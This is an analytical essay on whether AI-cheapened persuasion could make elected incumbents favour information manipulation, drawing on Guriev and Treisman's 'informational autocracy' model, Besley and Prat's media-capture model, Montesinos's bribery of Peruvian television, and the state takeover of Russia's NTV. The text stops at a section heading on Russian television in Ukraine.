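# Whether cheap AI persuasion makes rule by manipulation more likely in democracies

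## What it means to rule by manipulating information, and what it costs

Rule by manipulation means staying in power mainly by distorting what citizens know or believe, while elections and courts formally continue. Such a government buys off some newspaper owners and editors, pressures others, and then wins votes that it might plausibly have won fairly. It rarely bans the opposition or closes every newspaper. Scholars have studied the practice mostly in countries that no longer counted as democracies, such as Vladimir Putin's Russia or Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore. Yet many of these leaders first took office by winning an election, and any leader or party in office could use most of their methods.

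AI makes synthetic persuasion (persuasive text, images, video or conversation that a machine produces) very cheap. An incumbent who wants to stay in office can deliver results that voters like, or can try to change what voters believe about the results. If the second route becomes much cheaper, elected leaders may have more reason to manage beliefs than to govern well, depending on what else they have to pay for when they rule this way. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman have worked this out in the most detail.

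### Guriev and Treisman's theory

In Guriev and Treisman's formal model (*How Modern Dictators Survive*, 2015), a leader is either competent or incompetent, and most citizens cannot tell which. They can see how well they live, but a bad year may come from bad government or bad luck. Only a small "informed elite" knows both the leader's competence and the state of the economy.

The game runs as follows. The economy has a good year or a bad one, and good years are likelier under a competent leader. The leader then divides the national income:

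income = living standards + propaganda + censorship + co-optation

Living standards here include public services as well as private spending. Co-optation means buying the silence or support of informed people such as journalists, judges and politicians. An extension of the model adds police. Each group within the elite either takes the money or tells the public, through independent media, that the leader is incompetent. The citizens then decide whether to keep the leader. They know their own living standards, whether the propaganda convinced them, and whether any criticism got through, but they don't see the budget.

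In the model, a competent leader spends nothing on manipulation, because real competence is easy to demonstrate. An incompetent leader has to fake the evidence, which costs money and sometimes fails. A convincing message is therefore somewhat more likely to come from a competent government, so citizens can sensibly listen to propaganda even though they know that every leader wants to look good.

The faking works because of a disguise. An incompetent leader who happens to get a good year can skim off the surplus and spend it on manipulation, which leaves citizens exactly as well off as a competent leader would leave them in a bad year. From below, the two situations look the same. The leader's chance of surviving such a year is

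[1 − (1 − x)(N − n)/N] × P/P̂

where N is the number of elite groups, n the number that the leader has bought off, x the share of critical messages that the censors block, P the spending on propaganda, and P̂ the price of propaganda that convinces for certain. The bracket is the chance that no criticism reaches the public. The last term is the chance that the propaganda convinces.

Most of the theory's conclusions follow because these two chances multiply. Propaganda complements both censorship and co-optation, since each unit of it helps the leader more when critics are quiet. Censorship and co-optation substitute for each other, because a critic who has been bought off sends no message to censor. If the leader has bought off no critics and blocked no messages, the bracket is zero, so no amount of propaganda helps.

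Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a good year brings in 10 units more than a bad one, and that fully convincing propaganda and complete censorship would each cost 20. A leader who relies on censorship does best by splitting the 10 units evenly between propaganda and censorship. The propaganda then convinces the public one time in four, the censorship keeps critics unheard one time in four, and the leader survives one time in 16. Now suppose the leader instead pays the elite to stay quiet, at a price of three units for every unit spent on propaganda. The price rises with propaganda because speaking out matters more when the public would otherwise believe the leader. The leader then spends 2.5 units on propaganda and 7.5 on payments, every critic stays quiet, and the leader survives one time in eight.

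Guriev and Treisman prove that this ranking is general: wherever both arrangements are possible, co-optation gives the leader better odds. But a leader cannot always choose it, because the price of each elite group's silence depends on what the other groups do. If a few groups defect, the leader spends the money saved on propaganda and censorship, and the extra propaganda can make speaking out more worthwhile for the remaining groups. They may then defect too, leaving the leader to rely on censorship. Cheaper propaganda also makes the elite's silence more expensive, which pushes the leader toward censorship.

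In the same example, suppose that half of all possible leaders are competent, and that good years come 70% of the time under a competent leader and 30% under an incompetent one. When times are lean, the broadcasts are convincing and no critic has spoken, the leader is eight times likelier to be an honest, competent one who had bad luck than an incompetent one whose deception went unexposed. A citizen who started at even odds should now be 89% sure that the leader is competent. An incompetent leader who avoids exposure therefore ends the year with a better reputation than before, though nobody's life has improved.

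This works only while economic shocks are modest. If good years are far richer than bad ones, an incompetent leader who gets a good year can afford so much manipulation that good news is no longer evidence of competence, and citizens remove any leader who presides over a bad year.

Unless force is unusually cost-effective, leaders in the model use police against the public only after other methods have failed, so citizens can infer from violence that the leader is in trouble. Guriev and Treisman give the example of Ukraine, where a tape surfaced in 2000 that seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in the killing of a journalist. The tape set off protests that led to the Orange Revolution four years later.

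They wrote this about dictators, but they add that the model also fits most illiberal democracies. The main difference is that citizens can remove an elected leader by voting, which is far easier than revolting. That should make them quicker to replace a leader whose competence they doubt. But an incompetent leader can still fool them. In the example, voters who believe their leader is 89% likely to be competent have no reason to switch to a newcomer who is only 50% likely to be.

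The model does not fully apply to elected leaders because competence in it is fixed. A leader decides how much of the budget reaches citizens, but cannot work harder or appoint better ministers. The model therefore helps explain how bad leaders survive, but not whether cheap persuasion would tempt a capable leader to stop trying.

### The evidence for a shift from violence to manipulation

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) define an informational autocracy as a regime that survives by convincing the public it is competent, using little open violence. (In their later book they prefer "spin dictators", which means the same thing, according to Guriev on the podcast Democracy Paradox in 2023.) They tested the idea against history. If such regimes are replacing older dictatorships, recent autocrats should kill and jail fewer people than earlier ones.

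They collected data from more than 950 sources on every leader who came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a nondemocracy. They define a nondemocracy as a country scoring below 6 on the Polity scale, a standard rating that runs from −10 to +10. They grouped the leaders by the decade in which each took office.

| Share of leaders with | Earlier cohort | Leaders who took office in the 2000s |
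|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| A first term that began with an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The last cohort contains only 32 leaders, so 28% is nine people. Still, the drop is large, and leaving out dictators who faced civil wars makes the recent fall steeper. Better human rights monitoring should have raised the recent counts, so the true decline is probably bigger than the table shows.

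Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The share of nondemocracies with an official ideology fell from 42% in 1983 to around 20% in the 1990s and 2000s. Elections also spread, and the share of nondemocratic elections in which observers alleged media bias toward the incumbent rose from 35% in the early 1990s to 58% by 2012.

Guriev and Treisman also counted words in the speeches of 18 leaders. Words related to violence made up 1.41% of the speeches of overt dictators such as Stalin and Franco, compared with 0.51% for informational autocrats and 0.65% for democratic leaders. Informational autocrats used more words about economic performance (2.28%) than even the democratic leaders did (1.87%). Lee Kuan Yew's addresses had about as much economic vocabulary as briefings from the International Monetary Fund. The sample is small and was limited by which speeches were available. But the researchers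 had picked their informational autocrats by low counts of killings and prisoners, so the selection did not guarantee the result.

The most direct test is whether educated people see through manipulation more often than others do, as they should if it works. Guriev and Treisman used the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017 and took a completed university education as a rough stand-in for membership of the informed elite. Graduates and non-graduates judged press freedom alike where the press was free, but where it was least free, graduates were almost 8 percentage points less likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than other citizens did in autocracies and flawed democracies (Polity scores of 6 to 8), but at least as much in consolidated democracies.

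The finding on flawed democracies matters most for elected leaders, because it suggests that the pattern starts before a country stops counting as democratic. It is weaker evidence about what causes the pattern. University may give people better information about a leader's competence, as the theory requires, or it may make them like strongmen less. Guriev and Treisman found that graduates in nondemocracies are more satisfied with their lives than other people, so general dissatisfaction does not explain the gap.

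Leaders might prefer manipulation to violence partly because it may be safer for them. Among nondemocratic leaders who left office between 1946 and 2013, those with no recorded political killings had a 36% chance of exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 86% for those with more than 10,000 killings a year. The researchers do not claim that killing fewer people caused the difference.

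### Objections

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether manipulation replaces repression. In Guriev and Treisman's model, force against the public is a substitute for manipulating information. *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, 2025) reaches the opposite result with a model in which harsher treatment of a regime's opponents makes persuasion more effective, and a regime that can aim repression at its least supportive citizens manipulates everyone else more intensively. *Information Manipulation and Repression* (Lamberova and Sonin) reports supporting evidence from Russia's response to COVID-19. Among 83 regions, those with more politically motivated arrests also tended to have more manipulated information.

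The two sides disagree mainly about what the public learns from repression. Repression undoes the propaganda if ordinary citizens see it and take it as a sign of weakness, but it helps if it falls on a few skeptics and everyone else either never hears of it or believes the victims were criminals. Guriev and Treisman themselves describe leaders who charge dissidents with embezzlement or traffic offenses. Research reviewed in Talgatova's *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026) likewise suggests that disguised repression reduces public support for dissidents more than open repression does. So the decline in visible violence is well supported, but it does not show that informational autocrats could manage without coercion.

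In the model that Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues present in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, censorship makes propaganda work better but also deprives the government of information it needs when deciding whether to repress. A government that censors precisely represses only as a last resort in this model.

Russia is the hardest case for the theory. It was one of the original examples, but its government has since turned to open force. In *Spin Dictators*, a review of the book that expanded Guriev and Treisman's argument, Bronnikov (2023) asked what other countries should do about rulers who go back from manipulation to fear. Treisman has accepted in The Conversation that such rulers may revert to the old tactics in a crisis. New technology also does not push every government toward persuasion. In an extract from their book that the Carnegie Corporation of New York published,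 Guriev and Treisman say that the rulers of China and Saudi Arabia have digitized the fear-based model instead of replacing it.

Classification is another weakness, because many regimes fit neither type. Treisman told RevDem in 2022 that more than 40% of nondemocratic leaders in 2015 were spin dictators and fewer than 20% were pure fear dictators. That leaves roughly two in five as hybrids. In another review of the book, also titled *Spin Dictators*, Alderman asked whether scholars need one more two-way division that real regimes do not fit. She added that counts of political prisoners and opinion surveys under authoritarian rule are hard to trust, though she accepted that the trend toward spin is real.

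Alderman's doubts about the theory's optimism matter more for rich democracies. Guriev and Treisman hold that in highly modern countries the informed elite is too large to buy off and private media are too costly to censor, so only democracy is stable. At middling levels of development, either democracy or rule by manipulation can last, depending on how far the state can dominate political communication. They cite Taiwan as a country that escaped such rule by developing. Alderman replies that nobody yet knows whether development leads to democracy, and that Guriev and Treisman overlook polarization and inequality. A large educated class protects a country only if its members still agree on what is happening and can still get other citizens to listen.

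Finally, some propaganda may not aim to persuade anyone. Erin Baggot Carter and Brett Carter, who presented their study of propaganda in autocracies at Stanford in 2023, argue that where elections do not constrain a ruler, propaganda serves to intimidate. An elected incumbent who can still lose needs voters to believe the propaganda, so Guriev and Treisman's account fits that case better than it fits a police state.

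### Competitive authoritarianism and ordinary spin

Informational autocracy overlaps with competitive authoritarianism, a better-known category named by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. In a competitive authoritarian regime, elections are real and the opposition can win, but the incumbent abuses the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. The term informational autocracy refers instead to how a leader keeps power, which is by making the public think well of them.

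A country can fit both descriptions, as Viktor Orbán's Hungary did, or only one. Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe held contested elections but relied heavily on beatings. Guriev and Treisman count some Middle Eastern and North African monarchies as informational autocracies, although nobody there can vote the ruler out.

Informational autocracy is hard to distinguish from ordinary political spin, since every politician wants to look competent. Guriev and Treisman call its boundary with low-quality democracy fuzzy, and name Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Cristina Kirchner in Argentina as leaders who combined features of both. Their model suggests a workable test, which is whether the government pays to keep its critics quiet as well as praising itself. If critics can answer freely, the self-praise is spin, and they will usually catch an incompetent government. By this test, an incumbent who quietly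 arranges for a friend to buy the main television station has moved further toward informational autocracy than one who hires a hundred speechwriters.

### Four costs

The following sections divide an incumbent's expenses into four kinds, because a single figure for propaganda is too coarse for comparing cases as different as a bribed broadcaster and a chatbot. This division is an analytical aid and does not come from Guriev and Treisman or any other source.

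The cost of production is the money spent on writers, studios and paid commentators to make persuasive content. AI cuts this cost more directly than the other costs of manipulation.

The cost of reach is the cost of getting people to see the content and attend to it. Cheap content may even raise it. As Talgatova observes, the abundance of material online and the scattering of audiences limit any government's power to make everyone watch the same thing. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a single price, P̂, covers both production and reach, because it is the price of a message that convinces the public. Free text lowers P̂ only by the share that went to writing.

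The cost of silencing is the cost of keeping rival sources from being heard. It covers censorship, co-optation and media capture, which is government control of formally independent media through ownership, advertising money, bribes or regulation. Private companies bear some of this cost. Talgatova notes that private media firms in Russia disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages without any explicit order from the state. Spending on silencing can also rise when the economy weakens. Turkey's economic growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, while the number of journalists in its jails rose from 4 to 49. Guriev and Treisman interpret this as the shift toward censorship that their model implies, although two years of data from one country cannot establish it.

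A government can silence an awkward story by burying it under thousands of distracting posts, without deleting anything. This tactic is known as flooding. If AI makes the posts free, it also makes this kind of silencing cheaper, provided that the posts reach the people who would have read the story.

An incumbent can lose votes, office or liberty when manipulation is exposed. This risk matters most for covert propaganda, meaning government messages that hide the fact that the government made or paid for them. In the model, one credible criticism that gets through ends the leader's rule. Real incumbents often survive exposure, and how much they lose depends on whether courts, auditors, rival parties and voters act on what they learn. Cheap content does not directly reduce these losses, although a propaganda operation that needs no staff leaves fewer people who could reveal it.

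### Measuring persuasion

None of these costs means much without knowing what a message achieves once somebody has seen it. The usual measure is the persuasion rate, the share of people who receive a message and change their choice because of it, among those not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, give the formula in percent:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

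Here T is the group or area that gets the message and C is the comparison group. For each group, y is the share that makes the choice in question and e is the share that receives the message. The share that would have made the choice without the message is y_0.

Suppose a television channel that favors the incumbent reaches 40 percentage points more people in one area than in an otherwise similar area, and the incumbent's vote share is 4 points higher there. Then ten of every hundred extra viewers changed their vote (0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1). Half the voters already supported the incumbent, so those ten came from the other fifty, and the persuasion rate is 0.04 / 0.4 / 0.5 = 20%.

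The adjustments matter because raw effects mislead. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, visits from canvassers raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. But the canvassers reached only 27% of the households on their list, and after adjustment the persuasion rate was 15.6%. Postcards with the same content had a persuasion rate of 1.0%. The channel can therefore matter more than the words, so good writing alone may not make machine text persuasive.

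Researchers seldom observe y_0, so they usually substitute the comparison group's figure. When they do not know how many people saw a message, they often assume that everyone did, which lowers the estimated persuasion rate. Overestimates may be more common, because the standard formula often overstates the true causal rate, according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023). The rate is also a net figure, so people whom a message drove away cancel out some of those it won over.

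Even a rough persuasion rate is enough to estimate how many people an incumbent must reach to gain one vote. The number is 1 divided by the product of the persuasion rate and the unconvinced share of voters. If half the voters are unconvinced, the incumbent must reach 10 people at a rate of 20% and 200 at a rate of 1%. If each exposure costs ten cents, a vote costs $1 in the first case and $20 in the second, even if the message was free to write.

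## Peru, 1998–2000: the price of buying silence

Incumbents seldom disclose what they pay to keep critics quiet, but many such payments made in Peru in the late 1990s are publicly known because the official who made them kept receipts.

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. Within five years annual inflation had fallen from over 7,000% to about 10%, the insurgents' leader was in prison, and Fujimori was very popular. He closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, then restored elections and won re-election in 1995. The constitution barred a third term, so he persuaded Congress to override the limit and ran again in 2000.

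Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service, managed this hold on power. The army had dishonorably discharged him years earlier on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He bribed judges, opposition politicians and media owners while elections and courts continued. In American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, the economist John McMillan calls this the reverse of ordinary corruption, because Montesinos paid bribes to exercise power. Investigators also traced over $200 million to his foreign accounts.

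In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used Vladimiro Montesinos's records to compare the bribes he paid to the institutions that might have restrained the government. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

### Why the records survive

Montesinos demanded written receipts, made some recipients sign contracts, and had the meetings filmed. The films proved that the recipients had taken the money, so anyone who turned on him would be exposed too. They could also destroy President Fujimori, so he could not safely fire Montesinos. Montesinos also needed records to keep track of who had promised what, because he was dealing with more than 1,600 people.

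Montesinos could not go to court if someone took a bribe and broke the deal, so he usually paid in monthly installments. Recipients who expected another payment the next month had a reason to stay loyal.

After the government fell, Congress held more than 1,600 tapes and published transcripts of some. McMillan and Zoido combined transcripts of 66 meetings with receipts from a Peruvian journalist, testimony to Congress and their own interviews. Some of the witnesses were Montesinos's subordinates, who were bargaining for shorter sentences, so the researchers looked for a second source where they could.

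### The prices

| Who took the money | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Mostly $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | Mostly $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $1.5 million (Channel 4), $500,000 (Channel 2) | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is a guess. Surviving receipts add up to about $100,000 a month, and the rest assumes typical payments to 26 more judges for whom no amounts survive. The television total is also uncertain. McMillan and Zoido describe Channel 5's payments as similar to Channel 2's, but they also list a $9 million contract for Channel 5. If that contract ran for six months, as Channel 4's did, the three big channels cost $3.5 million a month. If Channel 5 instead received about as much as Channel 2, they cost $2.5 million. Either way, television cost several times as much as the politicians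 and judges combined.

The payments also served different purposes at different times. The contracts with Channels 2 and 4 ran from November 1999 to April 2000, spanning the election campaign. The deals with opposition members of Congress came in April and May 2000, after Fujimori's party had won only 51 of the 120 seats, and gave him a majority.

### The Channel 2 contract

McMillan and Zoido printed the Channel 2 contract in English in an earlier version of their paper. It ran until April 9, 2000, the day of the first round of voting. The owners signed by name, while Montesinos appeared only as "the Contractor" and kept the sole copy. He paid $500,000 a month in advance. In return, the channel agreed not to broadcast political advertisements, candidate interviews or anything else about politics without his approval. The owners had to review the headlines and contents of every news program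 with him each day, and he could veto any journalist.

Each month the channel also gave him a letter of credit for the sum it had received, which he was to burn at the end of the month if the channel had kept to the agreement. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week.

The media received more than cash. The state became Peru's biggest advertiser, and its spending on advertising rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999. Media companies that owed taxes could settle the debt by running free advertisements for the government health agency. Montesinos also persuaded a bank to refinance about $13 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed. Public advertising, which involves no cash handover that could be filmed, later became a main tool of media capture in Hungary.

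### Why television cost the most

About 95% of households in Lima owned a television, while *El Comercio*, the best-selling serious newspaper, had some 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million. On one tape, Montesinos dismisses the newspaper's print run and adds, "What worries me is Channel 4."

Montesinos wanted the television channels for their reach, but much of what they could charge depended on how many of them he needed. In Congress, Fujimori was ten votes short of a majority. Montesinos bought 17 of the 69 opposition members, twelve who switched parties and five who stayed in theirs as informants. If one asked too much, he could try another. Three of the five Supreme Court justices were enough to win a case, and by 1997 the government could dismiss 73% of the country's judges because it had made their posts provisional. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because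 any one of them could have broadcast what the others were hiding.

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models media capture around this problem. As in Guriev and Treisman's model, voters do not know whether the incumbent is good or bad. If the incumbent is bad, the news outlets may obtain proof. Publishing it attracts an audience worth *a* in total, split equally among the outlets that publish. The incumbent privately offers each outlet money to stay silent. If even one outlet publishes, all voters find out and remove the incumbent.

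Suppose there are five outlets. If they all published, each would earn a fifth of *a*, so it might seem that a fifth of *a* would buy each one's silence. But consider an owner who expects the other four to take the money. By refusing, that owner gets the story alone and collects the whole of *a*. Every owner therefore has to receive at least *a*. Buying four of the five is useless, so the incumbent buys all of them or none. The bill is

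n × τ × a

where n is the number of outlets and τ is what the incumbent must spend to give an owner one dollar's worth of benefit. The incumbent pays if the bill is smaller than r, the value of staying in office.

In a made-up example, the story is worth $500,000 to an outlet that has it alone, holding office is worth $3 million, and money reaches owners without loss (τ = 1).

| Independent outlets | Each outlet's earnings if all publish | Bribe each must receive | Total bill | Does the incumbent pay? |
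|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| 3 | $167,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 7 | $71,000 | $500,000 | $3.5 million | No |

The audience is worth the same $500,000 in every row. The total bribe grows because each new outlet adds another owner who could win that whole audience by being the only one to report the story. Higher transaction costs (τ) also raise the total. If τ rises to 1.5, buying five outlets costs $3.75 million and the incumbent gives up. Besley and Prat expect τ to be high where the law makes secret payments risky, and low where owners have other businesses that the state can favor.

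Peru had few enough broadcasters for the government to bribe. Prosecutors estimated that Fujimori's government appropriated about $600 million, or roughly $5 million a month over ten years. Montesinos's bribes to all three groups came to about $3.5 million a month. The comparison is rough because some of the stolen money may have paid for the bribes, but it suggests that the government could afford capture.

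Cheap content could also make capture harder. In Besley and Prat's model, new outlets enter by paying a fixed cost for journalists, technology and licenses. The lower that cost, the more outlets an incumbent has to buy. AI could lower it for honest newspapers as well as propagandists, although writing is only part of the cost of investigative reporting.

Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, argue that more outlets do not always make capture harder. In their model, many voters do not follow political news, so one small outlet cannot inform the whole electorate. When outlets are numerous, the incumbent can leave a few of them free and still win. An owner who refuses a bribe must then share the story with those free outlets and earns less from it, so a smaller bribe is enough to buy silence. If revenue also rises more than proportionally with audience, the total cost of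 capture falls toward zero as outlets multiply, so a hundred struggling news sites may protect voters less than six solvent broadcasters. In one version of the paper, they tested the idea on Europe's switch to digital terrestrial television, which increased competition, and found that media freedom from political influence declined.

### One tape and the channel nobody had bought

The government fell less than four months after the 2000 election. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, had taken a tape from his office that showed him paying opposition congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. Two other opposition congressmen obtained the tape, and one played it at a press conference in Lima on September 14. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and told Fujimori to be patient, saying they had the press under control.

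Montesinos had never bought Channel N, a small cable station with tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, which was financially sound and whose owners valued their reputation, so he may have been unable to buy it. He may also have thought it too small to matter. According to Loayza Ormachea (2024), in *Medios de comunicación, poder político y reelección presidencial*, Channel N carried the tape live. It then replayed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels soon broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people had already seen it or heard about it. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably spread the story further. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Some 1,600 people faced criminal charges.

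Exposure does not always have this effect. Kuchma, whose tapes surfaced in Ukraine in the same year, waited out the protests and stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido suggest several reasons why Peru was different. Growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and the blatant rigging of the election had already brought people into the streets. Television also helped protesters coordinate. People have little reason to protest alone, but a broadcast tells everyone about the crime and lets them know that everyone else has heard about it too.

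The tape was also hard to deny. Newspapers had accused the government of corruption for years, and Montesinos had muddied the accusations with denials and counteraccusations. That did not work against footage of a man handing over cash. Today, realistic synthetic video would let an incumbent claim that the footage is fake. Unless journalists could show where the tape came from, it might be no more effective than the newspaper stories were. Besley and Prat's model assumes that outlets can publish only verifiable information and that nobody can fabricate news, so it does not cover this case.

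### Do the prices measure how strong each check was?

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos paid the most to remove it. This revealed-preference argument supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, because a price also depends on what the seller will accept.

Television owners were much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth is the whole explanation, because the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe.

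Bargaining power is a more serious problem. A majority in Congress may have been worth as much to Montesinos as Channel 4 and still have cost far less, because he could choose among 69 sellers. McMillan and Zoido give bargaining power as one of their two explanations for television's price. To that extent, the price reflects how hard a seller was to replace as well as how much the institution restrained the government.

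The case of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, shows that the size of a bribe can be a misleading measure of the recipient's power. In 1997 his channel reported on torture within the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher later said that he had turned down $19 million for control of the news. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. A surviving receipt shows a $5,000 payment to a judge in the case. The small bribe makes that judge look like a very weak check, but the courts gave Montesinos a channel that, by Ivcher's account, $19 million had not bought. The seizure also led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation by the US House of Representatives, which helped the remaining owners to bargain.

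The list of prices also leaves out everyone who refused his money. Montesinos paid nothing for Channel N, which did him more harm than any channel he had bought. The prices are therefore better evidence of what he feared than of what could bring him down.

McMillan and Zoido's argument about how the checks fit together does not depend on the prices alone. They write V(M, J) for the value of control, where M is 1 if the incumbent controls the media and J is 1 if the incumbent controls the courts. They propose that

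V(1,1) > V(1,0) > 0 and V(0,1) = 0

A ruler gains something from controlling the media alone and more from controlling the courts as well, but nothing from controlling the courts without the media. The events of September 2000 fit this. Montesinos still had his judges and his majority in Congress, but neither saved him once the television channels began showing the tape.

### What the money bought

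Montesinos paid television channels mainly for silence. Five of the ten duties in the Channel 2 contract were prohibitions, and most of the others gave him control over the news the channel still broadcast. He could easily supply his own material, and even offered one channel a team of intelligence agents to serve as its investigative unit.

The tabloids did sell Montesinos content. At one of them, *El Tío*, a short piece cost him $500, a headline on the front page between $3,000 and $4,000, and a whole page inside the paper $5,000. But even there he was mostly paying to reach people who already read the paper. If a language model had written every headline for free, his bill would hardly have changed.

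AI would have saved Montesinos more on supervision. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock, and he added up the airtime for and against the government. Software can now do that work cheaply, which makes it easier to check that a bribed channel is keeping its promise, but the owner still has to be paid.

The strongest reason to think that cheap content still matters is that incumbents might flood the public with it instead of buying silence. An incumbent who can bury a story has less need to buy the outlet that reports it. Peru had an early version of this, when captured tabloids printed hundreds of stories smearing the journalists who investigated the government. Flooding could also make silence cheaper to buy. If it shrinks the audience an honest outlet can reach, then by Trombetta and Rossignoli's reasoning the incumbent can leave more outlets free and pay the others less. This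 extrapolates from their model, which does not include flooding.

The Kouri tape suggests a limit to flooding. The captured media were far larger than Channel N, yet people gathered in the street to watch a station they could not get at home. Flooding competes for attention, so it should work best on complicated or disputed stories that people don't go looking for, and worse on clear proof of a crime they already suspect. The Chinese government also uses flooding, but it can delete what flooding fails to hide.

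## Russia, 1999–2022: independent television and its removal

Montesinos paid millions of dollars a month to keep Peruvian television quiet, but his records do not show how many votes this won. An estimate is possible for Russia, because a national channel that opposed the government reached most but not all of the country during the December 1999 parliamentary election.

### What one dissenting channel did

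When Russia held its parliamentary election in December 1999, President Boris Yeltsin was ill and unpopular, and Vladimir Putin had been his prime minister for only four months. Less than three months before the vote, Kremlin officials had created a new party, Unity, to support Putin. The state controlled two of the three big television channels, and both promoted Unity. The third, NTV, was a private channel owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, and it campaigned against the party. NTV was independent of the government but not impartial, since Gusinsky favored some of Unity's rivals.

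About three-quarters of Russians could receive NTV. Reception in a town depended largely on old decisions about where to put transmitters, which had nothing to do with the politics of 1999. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing election results in places with and without the signal after adjusting for measurable differences between them.

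Where NTV was available, the government party's share of the vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' share was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. Because opposition-minded people may have chosen to watch an opposition channel, the researchers also looked at individual voters and took into account how each had intended to vote a month earlier. NTV viewers were still more likely to vote for the opposition.

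These effects are averages over everyone in the area, including people who never watched NTV, so turning them into a persuasion rate requires assumptions, for example that the signal turned half the voters in range into viewers, and that without it turnout would have been 64% and the opposition parties would have won 25% of the vote. Unity won about 23% nationally. If NTV lowered its vote share by 8.9 points among three-quarters of voters, Unity would have won about 30% without the channel.

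| | Without NTV | With NTV |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 64% | 60.2% |
| Opposition share of votes cast | 25% | 31.3% |
| Opposition share of all registered voters | 16% | 18.8% |
| Unity share of votes cast | 30% | 21.1% |
| Unity share of all registered voters | 19.2% | 12.7% |

The gaps in turnout and votes cast are the study's estimates, and the levels follow from the assumptions. The opposition gained only 2.8 points among registered voters, because its share of votes cast rose partly through other people staying at home. Dividing that gain by the share who became viewers (half) and the share who did not already support the opposition (84%) gives a persuasion rate of about 7%.

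NTV dissuaded Unity's potential voters at a far higher rate. Unity lost 6.5 percentage points among registered voters, or 13 votes for every 100 new viewers. Only about 19 of those 100 would otherwise have voted for Unity, so by this estimate NTV dissuaded two-thirds of them. If the signal had turned every voter in range into a viewer, the rate would still be about a third.

Voters had known Unity for only weeks and probably had little loyalty to it, so an established ruling party might have lost less. But one extra source also had a large effect in Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi controlled most television channels. *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which his side lost votes on a similar scale when independent digital television arrived. Both effects were much larger than those in a comparable study of the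 United States, where viewers already had many sources.

### How the state took NTV

NTV kept criticizing Putin after he won the presidency in March 2000. Four days after his inauguration that May, armed police raided the offices of Gusinsky's holding company, Media-Most. In June prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days on fraud charges. In July he agreed to sell the company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly, and the press minister signed an annex to the contract promising that the criminal case would end. Gusinsky then left the country and refused to complete the sale, saying that he had signed under duress. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities had used his detention as a bargaining tool.

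The state took control of NTV anyway, because its parent company, Media-Most, owed a great deal of money. Gazprom had guaranteed Media-Most's loans, and it used the debt and its shareholding to win control of the board in April 2001. Thousands of people rallied in Moscow to defend the channel, but Gazprom's managers occupied the studios before dawn. Many of NTV's journalists moved to another private channel, TV-6, which a court closed after a minority shareholder, an oil company's pension fund, sued. Their next channel went off the air in 2003.

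After the takeover, NTV kept its transmitters, brand and viewers, and only its news changed. On September 15, 2016, three days before a parliamentary election, the evening bulletins on NTV and the state's Channel One carried almost the same items in a different order. Both covered doping by American athletes and dirty tricks in the US election campaign, but neither covered the corruption scandals that an independent channel reported that evening.

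The takeover also shows how a government can silence a broadcaster for less money. In Besley and Prat's model, a bribe has to match what the owner could earn by publishing. An owner who expects to lose the channel or go to prison for publishing would earn nothing from it, so the bribe can shrink toward zero. Gazprom gained a working business from the takeover, whereas Montesinos had to pay his broadcasters every month.

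This method works only if prosecutors and judges cooperate. McMillan and Zoido argued from the case of Peru that control of the courts is useless to a ruler who doesn't control the media. But Russia's case suggests that a ruler who controls the courts first can use them to take over the media cheaply. Peru's government had used its courts the same way to take Channel 2 from Baruch Ivcher.

### Russian television in Ukraine

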